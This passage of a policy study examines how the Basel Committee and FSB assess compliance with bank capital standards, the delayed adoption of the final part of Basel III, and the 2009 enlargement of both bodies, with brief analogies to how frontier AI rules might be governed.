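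The EBA also looked for a way around the exemptions. Supervisors review each bank every year and can demand extra capital, and the EBA proposed guidelines for using this power where exempted derivatives created excessive risk. Companies objected to both the recommendation and the guidelines. EACT, which represents corporate treasurers, argued that the EBA was exceeding its mandate by even discussing whether to remove or redefine the exemptions. Deutsches Aktieninstitut (2016), an association of German listed companies, complained that the guidelines would partly override the will of legislators. According to Deutsches Aktieninstitut (2018), the Council and the Parliament then amended a bill to stop supervisors from regularly using their reviews to cancel out exemptions in the law.

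The legislators have kept both deviations. In 2019 they widened the small-firm discount, raising the limit from €1.5 million to €2.5 million of debt per firm and adding a smaller discount on anything above it. The EBA had already found no evidence that the original discount led banks to lend more to small firms, although it cautioned that it might be too early to tell. The Commission's proposal for the next round of capital rules left the derivatives exemption unchanged, which Deutsches Aktieninstitut (2022) approved of. The resulting law, which took effect in January 2025, adopted the Committee's revised method for calculating CVA capital and kept the exemption from it.

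The Basel Committee has assessed other EU rules since 2014, including those on liquidity in 2017 and those on stable funding and large exposures in 2022. For the capital rules, it relied on the EU's own progress reports, made each March from 2016 to 2019. The Committee currently plans its next full assessment of the EU's risk-weighted capital rules for the second quarter of 2029, more than 14 years after the first. It will cover the revised rules that were due in 2023, which several large members have been slow to adopt.

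### Changing the rules before the grade is final

The EU's record since 2014 suggests that a published grade does little to change a law that politicians want. The Committee has more influence before it publishes. Under the current handbook, a member sees its provisional grades about three months before publication and then has a few weeks to correct its rules. If it corrects a rule by the cut-off date, the assessors grade the corrected version. A member that needs longer can ask for a delay, normally of no more than three months, if the correction would make the rules materially better. A "compliant" grade can therefore describe rules that are only weeks old, though the report lists the corrections.

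The team assessing the United States found that its rules on internal models left out a number of Basel's minimum requirements, because the regulators relied on instructions to their examiners, many of them unpublished. On 18 November 2014, 17 days before the assessment was published, the US agencies proposed amendments to fill many of the gaps. The Committee had extended the cut-off date to the end of November, and the component received "largely compliant". The assessors wrote that the grade would have been worse without these steps. The agencies expected to finalise the amendments the following year. Under the current handbook, the proposed amendments would not count, because a member must finalise a correction by the cut-off date.

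This was not unusual. The Committee wrote in both of that day's press releases that many members had already amended their rules because of assessments, though it gave no number. Members can also improve a grade by arguing their case. In a preliminary assessment in 2012, the Committee graded the EU's draft definition of capital "materially non-compliant". By 2014 that component was "largely compliant", according to Bruegel because EU negotiators had persuaded the assessors that the effect was smaller than they had first thought.

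The US agencies corrected rules they had written themselves, but not the securitisation rule, which followed from an act of Congress. The EU's main deviations were also in legislation. In both places, the officials who dealt with the assessors could fix what was within their own authority and could only explain the rest. A cut-off date seems to help with problems that officials can fix themselves. In Switzerland, where the IMF had set target dates for its advice but no grade depended on them, FINMA left undone several things that needed no new law.

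### What a grade leaves out

RCAP assessors compare the text of a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel standards. They do not check whether supervisors enforce the rules or whether banks follow them, and they do not judge whether a country's banks have enough capital. Switzerland's capital rules received a "compliant" rating in June 2013, and when Credit Suisse failed ten years later, its capital ratio was still above the minimum.

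This limit can also make a member look worse than it is. The Commission complained that EU supervisors often demanded more capital than the law required, and that the assessors had ignored this. All 20 banks in the EU sample had capital well above the minimum, even after correction for the deviations. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported that the rating agency thought European banks' capital had improved notably despite the grade, though it wanted banks to calculate their risk weights more consistently.

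The grade also rests on the assumption that the standard is correct. The Swiss liquidity rules and the EBA's work on small firms both give reason to doubt that it always is. Using data from France and Germany, the EBA found that the discount roughly matched the lower risk of some kinds of small-firm loan, because small firms are less likely than large ones to run into trouble at the same time. For another large category, retail loans under banks' own models, the discount was too large. A member can therefore be partly right to depart from a standard, and the grade won't show it.

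Even so, the measurements made the argument over the derivatives exemption more precise. Politicians could call it a modest concession to industry before the assessment, but afterwards anyone could look up how many billions it was worth and which kinds of customer accounted for most of it. The European Banking Authority (EBA) did much of this work under a mandate in EU law, but the grade gave the EBA a reason to press for change. A body that graded national rules on frontier AI could compare legal texts in the same way and give governments a cut-off date for corrections. But if a country exempted some developers from safety testing, the assessors would have no capital ratio to recalculate and would have to judge how much the exemption mattered. A government that disliked the result could more easily call it a matter of interpretation.

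Bruegel expected the EU's deviations to reduce its influence in the Committee, on the principle that "compliance is influence", but such a loss is hard to find. The standard that the Committee agreed in 2017 gives loans to small companies without a credit rating a risk weight of 85%, compared with 100% for other unrated companies, which is a step towards the EU's position. The US agencies had likewise noted in 2014 that the Committee was revising its securitisation standard along the lines of their own formula. The Committee may have been persuaded on the merits in both cases. But a large member that departs from a standard also helps to write the next one, so it can wait for the standard to change instead of complying.

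## The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU: the unfinished last part of Basel III

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III, and its members committed to having it in force by January 2023. The EU's dispute with the Committee in 2014 was about the content of rules the EU had already put into force, but with the last part the problem is getting the rules into force. Almost four years after the deadline, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has any of it in force, and the EU has left out the piece that matters most to its trading banks.

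### What the 2017 package changed

The package deals mainly with the risk weights that banks calculate with their own models. A lower estimate of risk lets a bank hold less capital. In 2013 the Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Differences in modelling could raise or lower a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark.

So the Committee restricted the models. Banks may no longer use them for shareholdings or for operational risk (such as losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems), and they may no longer estimate for themselves how much they would lose if a large company defaulted. The Committee also added an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure from the Committee's standard method.

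Suppose a bank has €60 million of capital and its models put its risk-weighted assets at €400 million, for a capital ratio of 15%. If the standard method gives €800 million, the full floor is €580 million. The ratio then drops to 10.3%, just short of the 10.5% that Basel III requires, even though the bank's loans have not changed. The floor rises to its full level over five years.

The Committee finished the last part in 2019. It covers market risk, the risk of losses on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades. Banks went into the 2008 crisis with too little capital against complicated instruments such as collateralised debt obligations, which are claims on pools of debt. The new rules require a bank to hold more capital where it has too few real prices to model a risk reliably, and they put a floor under the results of its market-risk models too.

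The original deadline was January 2022, but the Committee extended it by a year to January 2023 when the pandemic began.

### Nine jurisdictions out of nineteen

The Basel Committee's latest count of adoption, as of 30 September 2026, covers 19 jurisdictions. It treats the EU as one and leaves out Russia, whose information dates from 2021. The whole package is in force in nine of them (47%). The credit-risk and operational-risk standards and the output floor are in force in around 85%, the standard for credit valuation adjustment (CVA, the derivatives charge from which the EU exempted most companies) in nearly 70%, and the market-risk standards in more than 40%. About three quarters of the members have at least published all their rules.

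These percentages give Indonesia the same weight as the United States. One rough correction is to count large banks instead of governments. Of the 29 banks on the FSB's November 2025 list of global systemically important banks, eight are based in the United States, seven in the EU and three in the UK. The other 11 are in China, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, which have adopted the whole package. Counting banks lowers coverage from 47% to 38%, or to a quarter without the five Chinese banks. For the credit-risk rules and the output floor, coverage falls from about 85% to 62%, because the American and British banks are not covered.

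The correction is crude, since it gives JPMorgan the same weight as a bank a quarter of its size and ignores that a bank's foreign subsidiaries follow the rules of their host country. It probably understates the gap in market risk, because the biggest trading businesses are mostly American and European. But it shows how a table with one row per member can suggest wide adoption when the members that matter most have not adopted the standard. This problem would be worse with frontier AI. If 17 of 19 governments adopted a safety standard but the United States and China did not, it would not cover the home countries of most leading developers.

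The Committee expects adoption to be "nearly complete" by the first half of 2027, because almost every member has announced a date no later than April 2027. The United States is hard to fit into that forecast. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026), published in May by the trade publication Risk.net, reported that the US proposal then open for comment had no deadline for adoption.

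### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the other two federal banking agencies first tried to implement the last part of Basel III in July 2023. Their proposal covered every banking group with assets of $100 billion or more. It would have raised requirements for common equity, the best-quality capital, by 16% at these groups, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The banks fought it fiercely, and one of their main complaints was that the agencies had set many risk weights above the Basel minimum. In a September 2024 speech, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that would have raised requirements by about 9% for the largest banks. Neither version became a rule.

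Michelle Bowman took over Barr's role in 2025, and on 19 March 2026 the agencies started again. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) announced three proposals, including one to implement "the final components of the Basel III agreement". ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports Fed staff estimates that the proposals, together with planned changes to the Fed's stress tests, would reduce required common equity by 4.8% at the largest banks, 5.2% at large regional banks and 7.8% at smaller ones. The Fed's board voted 6–1 in favour, with Barr, who is still a governor, voting against.

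It would be easy to conclude that the United States is using Basel III to cut capital, but the breakdown in Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) is more awkward than that. These are the estimated changes for the largest banks:

| Change | Effect on required common equity |
|---|---|
| Last part of Basel III, in its American version | +1.4% |
| Smaller surcharge for the eight global banks | −3.8% |
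| Stress tests, net | −2.4% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The Basel rules would raise requirements slightly. The cuts come from the surcharge and the stress tests, where the United States had required more than the Committee does. A member is entitled to drop such extras, so a peer reviewer could not object that it had broken a commitment.

The 1.4% figure, though, compares the proposal with existing American rules, not with the Basel text. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, counted more than 20 material deviations below the Basel standard. The most striking is in market risk. Basel lets banks use their own models but sets a floor based on the standard method. The American proposal has no floor and uses the standard method as a cap. If a bank's model produced a requirement of $10 billion and the standard method $7 billion, the bank could hold $7 billion. Barr also objected to preferential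 treatment for all securitisations. Basel reserves that treatment for those that meet certain tests of structure and transparency. Barr expected other jurisdictions to drop the floor too, and feared a "race to the bottom".

Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the deviations "modest". She pointed out that the largest one makes American rules stricter, because the proposal abolishes banks' internal models for credit risk, while Basel only restricts them. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer Barr's objection to the other deviations, and under the Committee's grading method a strict rule in one area can't make up for a weak one in another.

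The agencies now seem close to finishing. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, a Reuters article (Schroeder, 2026), reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the board's meeting as 10 December. A vote would settle whether there will be American rules, but banks would still need a start date. If the final text resembles the March proposal, foreign regulators will also have to decide how to judge the market-risk cap.

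### London and Brussels wait for Washington

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, at first planned to apply the last part of Basel III from January 2025. It moved the date to July 2025 and then to January 2026. In January 2025 it delayed the start again, to January 2027, citing a lack of clarity about American plans. It has since put off the market-risk rules on banks' own models until January 2028, five years after the Basel deadline.

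The EU applied the credit-risk rules, the operational-risk rules and the output floor in January 2025, two years late. The European Commission used its power to postpone the market-risk rules, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Both times it cited the need for a level playing field, since European banks would have had to hold more capital for trading while their American competitors did not. Freshfields also writes that UK and EU regulators delayed in response to the American position, although it names the European Central Bank, not the Commission, as the EU decision-maker.

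The American delay had a different cause, because domestic opposition stopped the 2023 proposal. But those who wanted lower American requirements also made comparisons with foreign rules. They called the existing American rules "gold plating" and said they put American banks at a disadvantage. So the British and the Europeans wait for the Americans, while American banks cite the looser British and European rules. Each argument is reasonable if one takes the other side's rules as given.

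Switzerland did not wait for other countries and put the whole package into force in January 2025, although UBS competes directly with the American banks. Canada also moved early, but in February 2025 it stopped raising its output floor, leaving it at 67.5%, partly because other countries were behind. The Committee still counts Canada's output floor as in force.

### The level playing field as a game

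A game with two countries, A and B, shows why waiting can make sense to each of them and still leave both worse off. Suppose adopting the rules gives a country 2 points, because its banks are safer, and gives its neighbour another 2, because fewer losses spread across the border. If only one country adopts the rules, it loses trading business worth 3 points to the other. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

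| | B adopts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by waiting whether B adopts (5 instead of 4) or waits (0 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both wait and get 0, although each would get 4 if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Announcing a date does not solve it, because each country still gains by missing the date.

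Now suppose a country loses 2 points if it is the only one to wait. Barr gave a reason this might happen: adopting the standards assures foreign regulators that American banks follow sufficiently strong rules, and regulators who lack that assurance can make life harder for those banks. A country that waits while the other adopts now gets 3 instead of 5, less than the 4 it would get by adopting. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both adopting and both waiting are stable outcomes.

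The second version fits the UK and the EU better. Both wrote the rules, set dates and had their banks prepare, which suggests they meant to adopt them. They stopped when they no longer expected the United States to follow. The second version fits the United States less well, because it hosts so much of the world's trading business that it has less to fear from being the only one to adopt the rules or the only one not to.

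Several things could end the cycle. Most obviously, the United States could adopt something close to the standard, and the British and Europeans would then have no reason to wait. If it adopts the weaker version, they may match it, which would end the delay but lower the standard.

Members could also put pressure on countries that fall behind. Supervisors already set capital requirements for the local subsidiaries of foreign banks, and they could openly require more capital where the home country has missed the deadline. Several large members would need to act together, because the first to try it alone would lose the banks' business.

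A third way is a conditional start. Each member would pass its rules in advance, and the rules would take effect everywhere on the same day, once the members that host most of the global banks had passed theirs. No member could then end up as the lone adopter or collect the 5 points for waiting while others went ahead. Many treaties take effect like this. But an American refusal would hold up everyone, including countries such as Switzerland that were willing to go first.

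The whole argument depends on how much business really moves. If the 3 in the table were a 1, both countries would do best to adopt whatever the other did. *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026), a post by a University of Michigan professor and the economists behind the Money and Banking blog, argues that the fear of losing business is exaggerated. American banks have earned higher returns on equity than European ones for more than a decade despite higher requirements, and banks' share of lending in the United States rose between 2011 and 2016, as regulators phased in the first part of Basel III. This is decent evidence about lending. But American banks may be more profitable for other reasons, such as a richer and more unified home market, and a derivatives desk can move from London to New York more easily than a mortgage business can.

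The Basel Committee's own way of putting pressure on members that fall behind is to publish grades, but its timetable does not help in this case. It plans to publish its grades of the UK's revised rules on risk-weighted assets at the end of 2028, those of the EU, the United States and Switzerland in the second quarter of 2029, and those of the last members in 2030. The assessments of the EU and the United States planned for the second quarter of 2027 cover the leverage ratio instead, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of risk.

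A grade on the American market-risk cap will come more than six years after the rules were due, and well after other governments have decided whether to copy it. The delay is just about tolerable in banking, because banks in 2029 will still be making loans and trading bonds. If governments waited six years for a grade on their frontier AI rules, the grade would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

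### What the members can say in their defence

The members have adopted most of what they agreed in 2010. The Committee has graded every member's basic capital rules and short-term liquidity rules, and by 2025 it had done the same for the rules on stable funding and on large exposures to a single borrower. The EU had adopted capital rules too, though they received a poor grade. Kress, who opposes nearly everything the American agencies have done lately, credits the first part of Basel III with raising the largest American banks' common equity from low single digits to about 13% of risk-weighted assets.

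The strongest evidence that the Basel III reforms were worth doing comes from the spring of 2023, when three sizeable American banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months and Credit Suisse had to be sold. The Basel Committee concluded that October that its reforms had shielded the global banking system from something worse. The Committee was judging its own work, but there are independent reasons to take the claim seriously. The largest firms had needed rescuing in 2008, whereas in 2023 the largest American banks, which faced the highest requirements, took in deposits that customers were withdrawing elsewhere, and eleven banks together placed $30 billion with First Republic to steady it.

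The standards also applied less fully to the banks that failed. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets. American regulators had exempted banks like it from the liquidity coverage ratio and let them leave unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities out of their capital calculations. Basel allows neither for a large international bank. This looks a little like a natural experiment in which some of the banks under looser rules failed while those under the strict rules survived.

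The bank failures of 2023 are an imperfect test of whether departing from Basel III does harm. The US government guaranteed all the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the Fed opened a new lending programme, so nobody knows how far the panic would have spread otherwise. Credit Suisse was subject to the full rules and met them, but still failed. Full compliance would also have revealed only part of Silicon Valley Bank's problem. As Kress explains, the bank had classed billions of dollars of bonds as ones it would hold until they matured, which let it keep reporting them at their original cost. By the end of 2022 those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than it reported, against some $16 billion of equity, and even the full Basel rules do not count such losses.

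The 2023 bank failures support the first part of Basel III much more than the last. None of the three American banks failed because its own models had underestimated risk, so a finance minister who had put off the 2017 package could fairly say that it would have made little difference that spring. One of the March 2026 proposals does respond to those failures. It would make large regional banks count unrealised losses on the securities they might sell, which by itself would raise their requirements by about 3%. Barr supported that change but voted against the wider 2026 package.

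The members' other defence is that a standard for 28 jurisdictions has to be adapted to each of them. The FSB's interim monitoring report accepts this in principle, describing the agreed reforms as a baseline that members can tailor. Bowman gives a good example. The American ban on using credit ratings prevents regulators there from applying Basel's table of risk weights by rating. Basel lets countries in that position give sound companies a lower risk weight, but only if the companies have securities listed on an exchange. Many sound American companies are private, so the proposal drops the listing condition.

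The same defence does not apply to the market-risk cap, because the ban on ratings has nothing to do with whether a bank's own model should be able to raise its capital requirement. To separate the two cases, someone has to check whether a country's law or markets actually require each deviation. The Committee's grades don't do this, because a deviation counts the same whether or not the country has a good reason for it.

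Bowman also said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it at all. This would cause little alarm coming from most members, but the United States is home to eight of the 29 global banks, so her remark gives the others a reason to accept an imperfect American version of the standards.

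## The enlargement of 2009: new members, legitimacy and compliance

Founding members of the Basel Committee are responsible for the long delays to the last part of Basel III in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Until 2009 the Committee had 13 members, ten of which were the United States, the United Kingdom and eight countries of today's EU. That year it added 14 members, ten of them emerging or developing economies, and the Financial Stability Forum doubled in size as it became the FSB. Supporters of enlargement hoped that countries with a say in the standards would accept them more readily and apply them better.

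### Who joined

On 12 March 2009, the Financial Stability Forum (2009) invited the 11 G20 countries that did not yet belong to it, Spain and the European Commission to join. Until then, its national members had come from the G7 countries, Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. The next day, the Basel Committee (2009) announced that it had invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia. In a second press release in June, the Basel Committee (2009) also invited Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye, Hong Kong and Singapore. The EU became a member of the Committee in its own right in 2014.

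| | Start of 2009 | End of 2009 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories in the Forum, later the FSB | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| of which emerging or developing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Members of the Basel Committee | 13 | 27 | 28 |
| of which emerging or developing | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The FSB counts the EU as a 25th jurisdiction. The ten emerging and developing economies are the same in both bodies. They already knew the standards well and had been following them, though other countries had written them. India adopted the first Basel capital rules in 1992, and China had translated much of the Basel text directly into its own regulations.

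The original charter of the Financial Stability Board (2009) bases each member's number of Plenary seats on the size of its economy, its financial markets and how it divides responsibility for financial stability. It gave the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and Russia three seats each, and Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye one each. South Africa's only seat belonged to its finance ministry, so its central bank had none. In November 2014, the Financial Stability Board (2014) proposed a second seat for each of these five countries to strengthen the voice of emerging and developing economies. Based on the authorities named in the charter, the change raised these economies' share of the national and EU seats from 19 of 54 (35%) to 24 of 59 (41%).

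The Plenary decides by consensus, so these shares matter less than they would if it voted. A second seat mainly lets another senior official hear the arguments and report them to a different ministry at home.

For non-members, the FSB set up six regional groups in 2011, covering the Americas, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, Sub-Saharan Africa, and the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics). According to the Financial Stability Board's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* page, an official from a member and one from a non-member co-chair each group. The groups reach about 70 jurisdictions outside the FSB. Non-members can use them to comment on the FSB's plans and warn of vulnerabilities. But the groups are also meant to promote international standards in each region, and the Plenary still makes the decisions.

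### Legitimacy from a say and from results

A body like the FSB has legitimacy when people accept its right to set standards. Political scientists call this input legitimacy when it comes from giving those affected a say in the standards, and output legitimacy when it comes from the standards working. Mario Draghi, then the Forum's chair, appealed to both in March 2009 when he argued that it had to include the leading emerging economies "to be effective and retain legitimacy". Reuters' *Türkiye to join Financial Stability Forum* (2009), which quotes him, added that the Forum would then have to give more weight to what those economies wanted.

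The financial crisis weakened the founding members' case for keeping the Basel Committee small. Before 2009, the Committee had often defended its small membership by arguing that its members' banks dominated world finance. By 2009, governments were rescuing those banks, which had operated under rules the Committee had written, while countries with no seat on it suffered the fall in trade and investment.

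The Committee agreed on the main parts of Basel III in September 2010, 15 months after it invited the last of the new members, even though consensus is harder to reach among 27 members than among 13. In an American Banker interview, *Basel III point man answers critics of the capital rules*, the outgoing head of the Committee's staff mentioned with some pride that it had doubled its membership in the middle of this work. However, the new members may have had too little part in the negotiations to slow them. The main disputes over Basel III were between the United States and Europe, as they had been before.

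Adding members cannot answer another complaint about the Committee's legitimacy, which is that it does not represent governments. The book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* points out that the people on the Committee are officials of central banks and supervisory agencies. Enlargement brought in more agencies but no parliaments. Members of the European Parliament dismissed the Committee as illegitimate after the EU's poor grade in 2014. In 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican on the US House Committee on Financial Services, wrote to the Federal Reserve to object that it was negotiating standards "among global bureaucrats in foreign lands". Both objections came from legislators in founding jurisdictions, which already had officials on the Committee.

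### Who chairs, drafts and gets changes made

A country with a seat has the right to attend meetings and to object. Its influence, meaning how much its presence changes the texts, is much harder to observe because the meetings are private.

According to the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance*, ten people chaired it between 1974 and 2024, all from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden or the United States. All five chairs of the FSB have been American, Canadian or European. Canadian, American, Japanese and Swiss officials chair the FSB's four standing committees. Who holds the FSB chair matters because the chair recommends who should lead the committees and proposes the membership of the Steering Committee, which decides what reaches the Plenary and in what form.

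Leadership at the next level down in the Basel Committee is more mixed. Three of the eight people who lead its four permanent groups come from authorities that joined in 2009: the Bank of Mexico, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the South African Reserve Bank. Hong Kong's Arthur Yuen, who led the FSB's second review of Switzerland, co-chairs the group that develops the standards. So the newer members do some of the drafting, although Hong Kong is a rich financial centre that already belonged to the Forum, and its officials need little help getting their views considered.

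*Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (Walter 2019) is the fullest study of what happens inside the meetings. Andrew Walter, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, spoke off the record with current and former senior officials from rich and emerging G20 countries, including in Beijing and Jakarta, and read their agencies' public statements. His study covers nine emerging members, leaving out Saudi Arabia because of its high income per head.

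Indian officials were the most critical. Duvvuri Subbarao, who ran India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, wrote that the rich countries would typically "stitch up a deal at a conclave ahead of the meeting" and present it for approval. He concluded that emerging markets "have a vote but not a voice". A later deputy governor, N. S. Vishwanathan, thought this was slowly changing. Officials from Indonesia, which has less weight than China, were generally content with their influence on the subjects that mattered to them.

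Some obstacles are practical. Regulators from one emerging member told Walter that they lacked the detailed data on individual banks they needed to participate fully in some technical discussions. A country whose banks do little trading in complicated derivatives has few officials who can argue about how to measure the risk. Its banks also seldom lobby on the Committee's proposals, while American and European banks send long comments with calculations attached.

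Emerging members have still won some arguments. Between 2009 and 2011, they objected that proposed capital rules would make it more expensive for banks to finance trade. Development banks and European members of the Committee shared this concern, and the Committee's solution satisfied them. Later, some members wanted banks to hold capital against bonds issued by their own governments, which usually have a risk weight of zero. Several rich and emerging members opposed the change, and in December 2017 the Committee announced that it had no consensus and left the zero weight in place.

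India had less success when it argued that higher capital ratios would slow growth in emerging economies. Its objections to rules that make the largest banks issue extra debt to absorb losses if they fail also had little effect. India feared these rules would affect countries where those banks have subsidiaries. In both disputes, the founders had already committed themselves to stricter rules and the emerging members had few rich allies.

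On this evidence, emerging members can sometimes stop or soften a proposal, particularly when Europeans agree with them, but they seldom start one. China is the most likely exception. Other participants told Walter that its influence had grown since 2009, though it was still less than that of the United States or the main European members. The FSB adopted a change that China had wanted when it renamed its annual report on "shadow banking" as a report on "non-bank financial intermediation". This was a modest victory, but the name matters to a government that doesn't want a large part of its financial system to be seen as disreputable.

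### Ownership or consent

Walter takes a fairly favourable view of the enlarged bodies. Every country invited in 2009 joined at once, and in the following decade none left or threatened to leave. Emerging countries unhappy with Western control set up their own institutions for development finance, trade and emergency lending, but they have no rival to the Basel Committee. A group of Asian central banks floated the idea of one in the early 2000s, but nothing came of it, and when Walter asked officials about an "Asian Basel" in 2019, they often seemed puzzled.

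He explains this mainly by what the members learn. Officials from countries with weaker regulators sit in working groups with the best-equipped agencies in the world, and they hear early about trouble in American and European markets that could spread to their own. Indonesian officials said that the FSB's 2014 review of their country had helped them move bank supervision from the central bank to a new agency. On this argument, the members learn so much because the founders dominate the discussions, so a body that shared control more equally might be less useful to the countries that gained control.

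Governments without frontier AI developers would have a similar reason to join an AI body. Few of them have staff who can test the most capable models, and they could learn how from governments that do. In return, they might accept a small say in the rules, at least for some years.

Walter's evidence for ownership has two weaknesses. He interviewed officials who take part in the Basel meetings and gain more than anyone from the learning and the status. He did not interview a broad sample of legislators or bankers, who bear some of the burden. He also suggests that an agency has less reason to complain about its influence in Basel when it needs the prestige of the Basel standards to resist its own government. The officials may therefore have kept quiet because of politics in their own countries.

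The other weakness is that staying requires very little of members. They decide how and when to apply the standards, a freedom Walter counts among the attractions. Under the Articles of Association, which the Financial Stability Board (2025) amended last year, any member may withdraw at any time and may stand aside from any activity or decision that conflicts with its own laws or policies. Leaving is easy, but because staying commits a government to so little, the fact that nobody leaves is weak evidence that members feel the standards are theirs.

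Enlargement therefore seems to have won much wider consent while giving the newer members only a little control. They agreed to have their rules assessed and published, which they had not been obliged to do before. In return they got information, some prestige and a chance to block what they strongly dislike. Most of them evidently consider this a reasonable exchange.

When Walter asked officials from emerging members whether neighbouring countries should join, most preferred to keep the membership as it was and deal with outsiders through the regional groups. Some admitted that communication in those groups ran too much in one direction, from the FSB and the Basel Committee to everyone else.

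### The countries outside

Most of the world's countries belong to neither of the two bodies, but many of them use the Basel rules anyway. Beck, Dafe and colleagues (2018) observe in *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* that regulators in many poorer countries are pressing ahead with Basel II and III although the standards fit their banks badly. A rule about how large banks may model the risk of their trading books doesn't help a country whose banks mostly lend to farmers and shopkeepers, and a small supervisory agency that spends a year learning it has less time for ordinary inspections.

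The policy brief *Navigating global banking standards* gives two reasons why countries with little input into the Basel Committee's rules adopt them. Politicians want to show foreign investors that their country is open to them, and banks that want to expand abroad need regulators there to trust their home supervision. Neither reason has much to do with whether the rules make banks safer at home. The Committee's legitimacy is therefore weak for these countries, both because they have little input and because the rules are of doubtful value to them.

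One remedy would be to let non-members join. New Rules for Global Finance, a group campaigning for wider participation, argued in its *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* that the FSB could not know whether outsiders would accept the duties of membership until it had asked them. To keep meetings manageable, it proposed that countries share seats in constituencies, as they do in the IMF. A task force of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, later suggested that countries from outside the G20 take turns on the Basel Committee, like the elected members of the UN Security Council. Some officials from emerging members told Walter they could support this. Neither body has changed its membership in this way, and the only jurisdiction to join either since 2009 is the EU, most of whose largest economies were already members.

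### Older and newer members compared

The official record of grades and deadlines, summarised in the table below, does not show the pattern we would expect if having a say in the standards made countries readier to follow them. The founders, who have had the most say, would have the best record, followed by the newer members. The table counts sets of rules, so the EU appears once, and it treats the EU as a founder because most of the founders were EU countries. The UK shared the EU's rules when assessors graded them in 2014, so it appears separately only in the later rows.

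| | Founders | Joined in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital rules graded by the end of 2014 | 5 | 4 |
| Graded "compliant" | 3: Canada, Japan, Switzerland | 4: Australia, Brazil, China, Singapore |
| Tracked for the last part of Basel III (without Russia) | 6 | 13 |
| Notable gaps in October 2025 | 3: EU, UK, US | 6: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico, Türkiye |

The first two rows use dates from the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, and the last row draws on the FSB's interim monitoring review. India also received "compliant" for its capital rules in 2015. Indonesia received "largely compliant" in December 2016, and its financial regulator correctly told the public that this grade was the same as the United States' and better than the EU's.

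The newer members have better grades than the founders, but the two groups are about level on deadlines, with gaps in three of six founders and six of 13 newer members. The Basel Committee reports that one more jurisdiction brought the market-risk standard into force in the year to September 2026, which hardly changes the comparison.

The newer members differ more among themselves. Of the five rich ones (Australia, Hong Kong, Korea, Saudi Arabia and Singapore), only Australia has a notable gap, compared with five of the other eight. India had taken no steps on the standard approach to credit risk, and Türkiye still had most of the package in draft. Several rich financial centres, along with China, Indonesia and South Africa, therefore adopt sooner than the founders, but the newer members as a group do not, despite the popular claim that they do.

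The date of the comparison matters too. In May 2019, Walter counted how many of 19 Basel standards each member had not yet begun to adopt. The emerging members lagged on average, though they had about as many standards left to start as the United States and fewer than Australia. China and Mexico were the slowest emerging members, but China has since put all of the final part of Basel III into force.

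### Why some newer members moved first

Where newer members did move quickly, it was often because of who writes their rules. Officials from emerging members told Walter that adoption was hardest when it needed a new law, because opponents could fight it in parliament. A central bank that can issue capital rules itself can copy the Basel text. The EU's exemptions for derivatives and the American treatment of securitisation both came from legislators.

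Some governments also wanted the standards for their own purposes. In the 1990s and early 2000s, China's leaders were restructuring their banks, and officials who favoured stricter regulation could present the Basel rules as rich countries' best practice. Officials in India hoped that adopting the rules would help Mumbai become a regional financial centre. In such cases a government carries out a reform it already favours, and uses the international standard to draft the rules and argue for them.

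There is little evidence for another claim regulators often make, that investors will punish a country that falls behind. Subbarao, for example, wrote that markets "shun economies which do not meet global standards". But several studies find at best a weak relationship between banks' reported Basel ratios and their market valuations, and finance ministry officials in some emerging countries doubted that investors had noticed their countries' progress. The threat may still help regulators persuade finance ministers, even if it is exaggerated.

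The assessments themselves also had an effect, and some of the best evidence for peer review comes from the newer members. India's central bank reported making a number of changes to its rules as a result of its self-assessment and the assessors' findings. The Turkish regulator made changes before the cut-off date of 20 January 2016. The South African Reserve Bank called the assessors' input "a key driver" of its improvements. The changes to the rules are real, though these remarks come from official replies printed in the Committee's reports, where politeness is normal.

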